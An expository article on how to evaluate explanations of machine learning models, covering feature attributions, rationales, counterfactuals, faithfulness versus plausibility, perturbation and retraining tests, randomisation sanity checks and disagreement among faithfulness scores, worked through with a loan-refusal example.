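# How to measure what an explanation adds to the transparency of an AI system

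## What it means for an explanation to add transparency

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. Early systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that its designers had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis when a doctor asked for the reason. Modern machine learning models are instead built by a training process that adjusts their internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The engineers who ran the training usually cannot tell from these numbers why the model produced a particular output.

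An explanation method produces an account of why a model gave an output. People want such accounts because they hope the system will become more transparent to them, so that a refused applicant would know what went wrong, or an auditor would notice that a model discriminates. It is hard to establish whether an account makes the system more transparent, and by how much, partly because the word "explanation" covers several different things.

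### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and missed two card payments last spring.

A feature attribution gives each part of her application a number for how much it mattered to the refusal. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), generates many altered copies of the application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), starts at the model's average output, adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how far each detail moves the output. How far a detail moves the output depends on the order, so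 SHAP averages over all possible orders. These averages add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's average refusal score is 20. The score is 30 given only her income, 40 given only the missed payments, and 70 given both. If income is added first, it contributes 10 points and the missed payments contribute 40. If the payments are added first, they contribute 20 and income contributes 30. SHAP reports the averages, 20 for income and 30 for the payments, which together account for the 50 points between 20 and 70. But if the bank ignores her income, the score falls by 30, from 70 to 40, rather than by the 20 that SHAP reports. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the chart can't tell that.

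A rationale picks out part of the input as the basis for the output, without assigning numbers. For example, it might pick out the sentence in an applicant's covering letter that mentions a short-term contract. For text, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups rationales and scored words together as "highlight explanations", and points out that single highlighted words cannot show how two parts of an input work together. If the model refused the applicant because the employer named in her letter did not match the one on her payslip, highlighting both names would leave the reader to guess that the mismatch was the reason.

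A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 but would have offered one at £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or act to change the next one, and argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. A refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change.

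If the bank's model is a language model, it can also produce a self-explanation, which is its own written account of why it gave its answer. People often read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, as an explanation too. Both are easy to read, but that is not evidence that they match the computation that produced the answer.

Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal activity. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity down into many patterns, each of which they hope will correspond to something a person can name. An explanation of the refusal might then list a pattern that is active on applications with irregular pay.

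### Faithful or merely convincing

Any of these accounts may fail to match the model or fail to make sense to the reader, and either failure can happen without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separate words for the two qualities, and Sun still uses them six years later. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible it seems to people, whether or not it is true of the model.

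Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by humans. Suppose the bank trains one on its loan officers' old refusal letters. The generator will write that the applicant's income is low relative to the sum she requested, and she will probably believe it, even if the model refused her because of her postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that plausibility without faithfulness might be the worst case in legal settings, such as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

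The LIME paper reports the opposite case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject and could make the explanation method look broken. However, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was a very good predictor within that dataset. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained after the researchers had removed many such words did worse on the newsgroups (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%). These results suggest that LIME's explanation was broadly correct, though they don't confirm the exact weights.

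Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. A panel of loan officers that rates explanations is rating their plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Because an explanation simplifies the model, a determined critic will always find an input for which it misdescribes what the model does. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs.

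### Transparency gain

Even a perfectly faithful account need not make anything transparent. A printout of every weight in the bank's model would be faithful, and useless to almost everyone. So it makes sense to define the benefit by what somebody can do with the explanation. The transparency gain is how much better a given person does a given task about the model with the explanation than without it:

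$$\text{gain} = \text{performance with the explanation} - \text{performance without it}$$

Suppose an auditor reads 100 applications and tries to predict what the bank's model decided on each. She gets 60 right. On another 100 of similar difficulty, this time with explanations, she gets 70 right. The gain is 10 percentage points. (One auditor and 200 applications do not settle much. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way, so the true gain could be zero.)

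How much an explanation adds depends on who reads it and what they use it for, so even a far larger sample would not justify recording that the method "adds ten points of transparency". A colleague who has worked with this model for years might score 78 without the explanations and 79 with them. Someone new to credit might score 55 both times because he cannot read the chart. If the auditor has to say how much more the applicant must earn to get the loan, the counterfactual gives the answer outright, whereas a list of attributions may hardly help. For predicting the next hundred decisions, the attributions could easily be more useful than the counterfactual.

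The gain also depends on what the auditor knows beforehand, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the model refuses 65 of every 100 applications. Someone who knew only that rate could answer "refused" every time and get 65 right, beating the auditor's unaided score of 60. If the bank had told her the refusal rate at the start, her unaided score might have been 65 and the gain 5. In that case, the refusal rate alone would have given her half of the original gain.

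Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this approach in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They fix a decision task and a way of scoring it, and define the value of an explanation as people's expected score with it minus their expected score without it, which can be negative. They warn about the refusal-rate problem in general terms: if people without the explanation do worse than the base rate alone would allow, the measured value can come out inflated, which they regard as a sign of a badly designed task. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the input and the output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The proof assumes that the reasoner already knows how inputs, outputs and the facts in question are related, which no real auditor does. The definition has to include the person because what such an explanation adds depends on what its reader could not work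 out unaided.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early experiment of roughly this kind. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions on other photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow when asked how the classifier told the animals apart. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The gain is large, but the students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and no control group took a second look without the explanations, so it is unknown how much of the gain a second look alone would have produced.

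An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a heat map, a text with its supposedly important words coloured in, that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was marked and would make better decisions, although the colouring had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. LIME heat maps raised people's accuracy by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and heat maps that coloured words at random raised it by 0.07, with overlapping error ranges. On another task, judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, none of the four kinds of explanation they examined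 raised accuracy by more than 0.01.

In both experiments people were judging the reviews, so the figures measure help with a decision and only indirectly what anyone learned about the model. Guo and colleagues also tested a task about the model itself, in which a judge decided whether a network's training data contained toxic comments, based on the most important patterns that a sparse autoencoder found in the network. Seeing one pattern did not improve the judge's accuracy and seeing five improved it by 0.04, although an ideal reasoner could have got nearly all the available benefit from three. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so the result is at best a hint about how human auditors would do.

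### Who takes the test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts methods for testing explanations into three levels, and later writers have largely kept this scheme.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "application-grounded evaluation" for tests with real users on the real task. A bank's auditors, for example, would work through live files with and without explanations, and the researcher would count how many wrongful refusals they caught. This is the most direct evidence available, but it takes specialists' time and needs careful design. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.

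Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Volunteers might predict the model's decision from an application and its explanation, or say what would have to change to reverse the decision. They might also pick the better of two explanations. This takes even fewer resources, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it measures only plausibility.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes some property of the explanation as a stand-in for its quality, without testing the explanation on people. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a decision tree's depth, where shallower trees score higher. A researcher can compute such scores for thousands of explanations overnight. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate once someone had shown in tests with people that the property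 helps.

Cheaper tests require more assumptions to conclude from their results that an explanation helps auditors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test those assumptions, and imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. They acknowledged that filling it in would be expensive, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application. More modestly, they asked that researchers' claims match their tests. For example, a researcher who has only counted the features in an explanation can claim that it is short, but would have to test it with auditors to claim that it makes them better informed.

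Testing at the top level doesn't settle everything either. In *Interpretability evaluation*, guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, Ward treats all three levels as ways of finding out whether explanations satisfy the people who receive them, and asks separately whether the explanations are faithful to the model. The random heat maps suggest that Ward is right to separate these questions, although it seems a little harsh to treat a test of whether auditors catch wrongful refusals as a measure of satisfaction.

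### No record of the true reasons

A bank can check a prediction that a borrower will default by waiting to see what happens, but it has no comparable way to check an explanation of that prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth" for explanations: the features that cause the outcome in the world, and the features that influence the model's output. Faithfulness concerns only the model. If the bank's model uses postcodes, a faithful explanation has to include the postcode, even though postcodes don't cause missed payments. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject scoring explanations against answers supplied by people, because those answers record what the model should have used. For models trained on real-world data, the correct list of features that influence the output is generally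 unavailable.

The bank can check some explanations by running the model again. It can enter £45,000 in place of £30,000 and see whether the counterfactual holds. But no single rerun can confirm that income "contributed 20 points", because that number is an average over many hypothetical inputs, and a different way of averaging would give a different number. Reruns show what the model does when the input changes, but someone still has to infer from that why it refused this applicant.

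Developers of the most advanced models face the same gap. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) discusses the system cards, the technical reports published alongside new models, for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. In these reports, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. Nobody knows the correct answers to such questions, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the tools, and Anthropic hedged most of the examples accordingly. The paper proposes testing explanation methods on questions of the same form whose answers a researcher can get by changing the input and running the model again. It acknowledges that success on these questions is of no direct use, since anyone with access to the model could have found the answers without the method. Failure is more informative, because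 a method that cannot find a cause that is easy to check gives little reason for confidence where the cause is hard to find.

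## Scores computed by changing the input or the model

Anyone who can run the bank's model can easily test an explanation of it, without having to judge whether the explanation looks right. If the explanation attributes the refusal to missed payments, the tester deletes them from the application, runs the model again and sees whether the refusal weakens. A perturbation test like this one changes parts of the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Other tests keep the input the same and change the model, because an explanation that stays the same whatever the model has learned cannot explain what it learned.

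### Deleting the rationale, or deleting everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, proposed two scores for rationales. Let $x$ be the whole input, $r$ the rationale, and $m(x)_j$ the probability that the model gives to $j$, the answer it chose after reading the whole input. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

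$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its answer when the tester deletes the rationale. Higher is better, since a model that loses the basis for its answer should become less sure of it. A negative value means that deleting the rationale made the model more confident. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when the tester keeps only the rationale. Lower is better, since the rationale alone should be enough to produce roughly the same answer.

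The two scores can pull apart even on a tiny model. Suppose the bank's model looks at three facts: $a$, the bank's own record of the missed payments; $b$, a credit agency's record of the same payments; and $c$, a short-term contract. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the refusal score is

$$0.6 \cdot \max(a, b) + 0.3 \cdot c$$

The "max" means that one record of the missed payments counts as much as two. All three facts count against the applicant, so $a = b = c = 1$ and her score is 0.9.

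| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

{a} is a better rationale than {c} by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the agency's record has the same effect on the score when the tester deletes the bank's. The Shapley values, which are the averages that SHAP reports, don't show which rationale is better, because all three facts get 0.3. The contract adds 0.3 whatever the order in which the facts are added. The bank's record adds 0.6 if it is added before the agency's and nothing if it is added after, which averages to 0.3, and the same is true of the agency's record. An applicant who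 saw three equal bars could not tell that a permanent contract would lower her score by 0.3, while getting one of the two payment records struck out would not change it.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. The whole application is a perfect rationale by both scores, and explains nothing. A comparison is only fair between rationales of similar length, so DeYoung and colleagues cut each method's list of important words at the average length of the rationales that human annotators had marked in that dataset. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also averaged over several, deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

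$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

where $|B|$ is the number of cut-offs and $r_k$ holds the words above the $k$-th of them ($r_0$ is empty). Sufficiency has an averaged version of the same form.

LIME had better averaged scores on both measures, in six of the seven datasets, than gradients (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word), attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much it draws on each word) and a random ordering. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.212, against 0.034 for the random ordering, and its sufficiency was 0.014, against 0.122. This is decent evidence for LIME, but LIME itself works by altering the input, so the test may favor it.

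Gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five, so the two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders on those five. The sufficiency gaps there were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, and some may be due to chance.

In the same experiment, a plausible explanation failed a perturbation test. The task in one dataset was to decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference. Attention agreed far better than gradients with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet deleting the words with the most attention left the model's confidence practically unchanged, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002. The model was bad at this task, and its answers may not have depended on much of the text.

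### Removing the input piece by piece

Researchers who work with images usually draw a feature attribution as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed scoring such a map by removing pixels gradually, the most important first, and plotting the model's probability for its original answer as they disappear. If the map is right, the probability should collapse early. The insertion curve runs the other way: it starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the most important pixels first, and the probability should climb early. The score in each case is the area under the curve. Writing $r_t$ for the most important fraction $t$ of the pixels,

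$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 m(x \setminus r_t)_j \, dt \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 m(r_t)_j \, dt$$

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Petsiuk and colleagues did not want to score explanations against people's own answers, because a classifier might recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, and a map that marks the road should then score well.

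These curves depend only on the order of the inputs. In the bank example, deleting the facts in the order a, b, c takes the refusal score from 0.9 to 0.9, then 0.3, then 0. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 0.55. The order a, c, b gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, with an area of 0.65, the worst possible for deletion on this model. Inserting the facts in that same order gives 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area is again 0.65, which is the best possible for insertion. Inserting a first adds the important information immediately, but deleting a first does not remove it, because the duplicate record b remains until last. SHAP gives all three facts the same value, so the tester's method of breaking the tie would decide whether SHAP came first or last.

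### Comparing the predicted change with the real one

A feature attribution contains numbers as well as an order, and a stricter test would check the numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how far the output will move when somebody changes the input. Their infidelity score is the average squared error of that prediction:

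$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\Phi(f,x)$ is the list of attributions, and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a range the tester chooses. The first term multiplies each attribution by the change to that input and adds up the results, which gives the predicted movement. The second term is the actual movement, and a lower score is better.

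An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the tester chooses, even if the model and the explanation stay the same. For example, SHAP's attributions for the applicant are 0.3 for each fact. If each change removes one fact at random, SHAP predicts a fall of 0.3 every time. The real falls are 0 for the bank's record, 0 for the agency's and 0.3 for the contract, so the infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/3 = 0.06. Another explanation that gives the two records 0 and the contract 0.3 has a perfect infidelity of 0. If the change instead removes all three facts at once, SHAP correctly predicts a fall of 0.9 and has an infidelity of 0, while the other explanation predicts 0.3 and has an infidelity of 0.36.

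Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the explanation method that scores best depends on which changes the score uses. Gradients score best when each change is a tiny adjustment to a single input. If each change removes a single input, the best method is to remove inputs one at a time and record the effect. Shapley values score best when the changes remove groups of inputs with a certain weighting. Yeh and colleagues present this dependence as a merit, because one formula unites many explanation methods and suggests new ones. It probably is a merit for someone designing methods, but an auditor cannot use the score to tell which explanation is more faithful until someone has decided which changes matter, and a vendor could choose changes that favour its own product.

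They also defined a score for stability, the largest difference that a small change in the input can make to the explanation:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

where $r$ is now the size of the largest change allowed. Wild swings between nearly identical applicants would be a reason for suspicion. But a bank that sent every refused applicant the same letter would have a perfect score, and Yeh and colleagues are clear that nobody should minimise this quantity for its own sake. They found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of slightly different inputs, usually improved stability and infidelity together.

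### Inputs the model has never met

All these scores assume that the model treats a deleted input as missing. But if the training data contained no loan applications without an income, for example, nobody knows how the model will respond to one. A large change in its output may then reflect how unusual the application is rather than how important income is.

When the input is an image, the tester's choice of background or filler affects the scores, even if the choice is sensible. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the tester adds pixels to a plain grey background and the added region happens to be oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore started their insertion curves from a blurred picture, which contains fewer sharp edges, and noted that this raised the scores of every explanation method. For deletion they filled the gaps with a constant colour instead, because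 a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier correctly identified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still there, and the first classifier had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

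Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, and replaces the most important pixels in each (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them) with the average colour. The tester then trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attributions are good, the replaced pixels should be the ones a model needs, so a larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explanation methods on three collections of photographs, and trained five models for each combination of method, collection and percentage.

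For three popular methods, removing the pixels marked as most important did no more damage than removing pixels at random, and usually less. The three were plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the 15 without squaring them, was no better than random.

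*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) partly supports this finding. It used ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a relative of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not drop much until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Several other methods did find pixels whose removal lowered accuracy.

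### Does retraining test the wrong model?

ROAR scores an explanation of one model by training another. Suppose the bank's model reads only the bank's own record of missed payments and ignores the credit agency's copy. An explanation that names the bank's record is then correct. But if the tester deletes that record from every application and retrains, the new model will learn to read the agency's copy and do just as well, so ROAR would give the correct explanation the lowest possible score. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than of whether it explains the original model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained model gains a clue the original never had, the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a classifier might recognise a bird from the outline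 of the deleted area.

Hooker and colleagues conceded that the retrained model differs from the original, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were useless or the same information was available elsewhere in the image. Testing at several levels of removal should distinguish the two, because redundant information would produce a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy was removed.

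They also offered a demonstration on artificial data, which I think supports their critics at least as much. 

Each example had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the answer, and the test used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as those 12 were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. But the same random noise, much larger than the signal, was added to every feature, and a model fitted to such data can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract the noise from the other four. If the original model did this, it relied on the 12 features, and its accuracy fell because it lost them. The retrained model could subtract the noise using only the four features it had left. ROAR correctly showed that the other 12 aren't needed to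 predict the answer, which is a fact about the data.

The test with retraining is suited to choosing which measurements to collect. The older test, without retraining, has an advantage when an applicant needs to know why a model refused her, because it examines the model that made the decision. However, the altered inputs it uses may be unlike the data that model was trained on.

### Randomising the model

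In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of damaging the input. Their test replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it learned in training, with random numbers. If an explanation still looks the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. They compare such explanations to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. The outlines often fall on the object that the classifier named, so they look like a convincing explanation, even though the edge detector doesn't use the classifier.

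Their first check randomises the weights one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output, and measures how similar each new map is to the original. Their second check shuffles the labels before training, so a picture of a shirt may be labelled "shoe". A large enough network can memorise the shuffled labels (theirs matched more than 95% of them on the training examples) but does no better than chance on new pictures. If the explanations for this network resemble those for a properly trained one, they reveal nothing about the relation between pictures and labels. For example, if a method draws the same map on a CT scan when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can hardly explain the diagnosis.

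Plain gradients changed under both checks, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the overall shape survived, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. An analyst who judged by eye could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

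*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks with a wider set of methods. It found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the model's weights were randomized. For integrated gradients, the correlation with the original map was close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, disputed the verdict on guided backpropagation. Many of the original tests used pictures with one object in the middle, such as a handwritten digit on a blank background. The correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds to the digit because there is nothing else in the picture. A good explanation method could therefore produce similar maps for both networks.

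They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name whichever belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the shape for the first network, the digit for the second, and only the espresso in the paired photographs. For random networks, it produced visibly different maps. Plain gradients did equally well, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method.

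The evidence here is mostly a few example pictures, but a few are enough to support the argument. Guided backpropagation depends on the model, at least for some tasks, and it failed the original check partly because of the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use an explanation method that is independent of the model, but they object that almost any method may pass the check when testers choose the tasks carefully.

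Passing the randomisation check shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. A program that used the weights just to seed a random number generator, and coloured the pixels accordingly, would pass every time. Researchers sometimes read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, applies the layer-by-layer check and finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Dependence on the weights is necessary for that conclusion but far from sufficient.

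The idea also applies to the patterns that sparse autoencoders find inside a network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure rated the patterns from these models about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Something like Yona and Greenfeld's point may apply here, since a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input text, and some of that structure is easy to name. Still, ease of naming alone is not evidence that the model learned a pattern.

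### When methods and tests disagree

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to score explanations, cites Krishna and colleagues (2022) for the finding that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model and input. Even the bank's three-fact model produces such a conflict. Removing one fact at a time gives each of the two payment records 0 and the contract 0.3, so the contract is the most important. Adding one fact at a time to a blank application gives each record 0.6 and the contract 0.3, so the contract is the least important. SHAP gives all three facts the same score. All three calculations are correct, so a bank that preferred not to talk about one of the facts could choose a method that ranks that fact lower. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate explanations.

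Tests of the methods also conflict. Plain gradients pass the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues but do no better than random pixels under ROAR. Guided backpropagation fails those checks, yet squaring and combining noisy copies of its maps gave the best ROAR results on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. The tests conflict partly because the randomisation checks measure whether an explanation depends on the model at all, while ROAR measures whether it finds the informative pixels.

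A score might also be an unreliable measure of what it is meant to measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) used methods that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They found that scores for saliency maps could be statistically unreliable, and that calculation details that vary between papers could change the outcome considerably.

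The 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10 showed signs of a more specific fault. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the gap closed when the researchers smoothed their maps too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) followed up this kind of effect. Blurring a saliency map uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, and it usually destroys some. If blurring improves a score, the score depends on something other than information about the model.

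In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues compared plain and blurred maps across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for a total of 81 comparisons. A standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them. It also improved the score in 78 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases. Another kind of blur, which replaces each value in the map with the largest one nearby, improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. Many of the improvements were small, but a fair test should not favor blurred maps so consistently.

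They also proved that a map containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than an accurate map. For example, when pictures have two pixels and the first alone determines the correct label, a map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does, can score better than one that correctly reports which pixel the model relies on.

In real photographs, the most likely cause is the shape of the removed area. Removing scattered pixels does little harm, because their neighbours carry nearly the same information, but removing a solid block can remove a bird's whole head. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using an explanation to choose the pixels, and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area.

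This affects how to read the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-scoring methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects, while the lower-scoring methods and the random baseline removed pixels scattered over the picture. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how clustered the removed pixels were, and a random map with clusters of the same size would have been a fairer baseline. Song and colleagues ask researchers to report how blurry each map is alongside its ROAR score, not to abandon ROAR. Their experiments cover only images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the bias may be quite different in text or loan applications.

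## Why faithfulness scores disagree: proofs and the case of credit refusals

Some conflicts between scores come from faults in the tests, and better tests could remove them. Others would remain even if testers computed every score perfectly. In the bank's three-fact model, the rationale {a} did better than {c} on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness, even though the scores were exact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask what kind of disagreement this is and what could justify choosing one score over another.

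They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the scores rank two explanations in opposite orders. One reversal is enough, so the label does not indicate how often the scores disagree in practice.

Their own example is a model with four features, whose output is 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. They score three attributions, using the two highest-rated features in each as the rationale:

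| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution has the best score in one column. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features produce an output of only 1 without the other two, so its sufficiency is the worst of the three. The model is an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

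### Three choices inside a score

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness score down into three choices. The tester chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the output it gave. The tester draws comparisons $\omega$ from a distribution $\nu$, grades the model's response to each with the rule $\ell$, and combines the grades with $\mathcal{A}$, which is usually an average. They rewrote eight published scores in this form, and each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

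| Family | Score | What the tester does | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Makes random changes of a chosen kind | The attributions predict how far the output moves | Average |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random groups of features with baseline values | Groups with larger total attributions lower the output more | Correlation |
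| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Deletes the rationale | The output falls | One comparison |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Replaces more and more of the top-ranked regions with random values | The output falls | Average |
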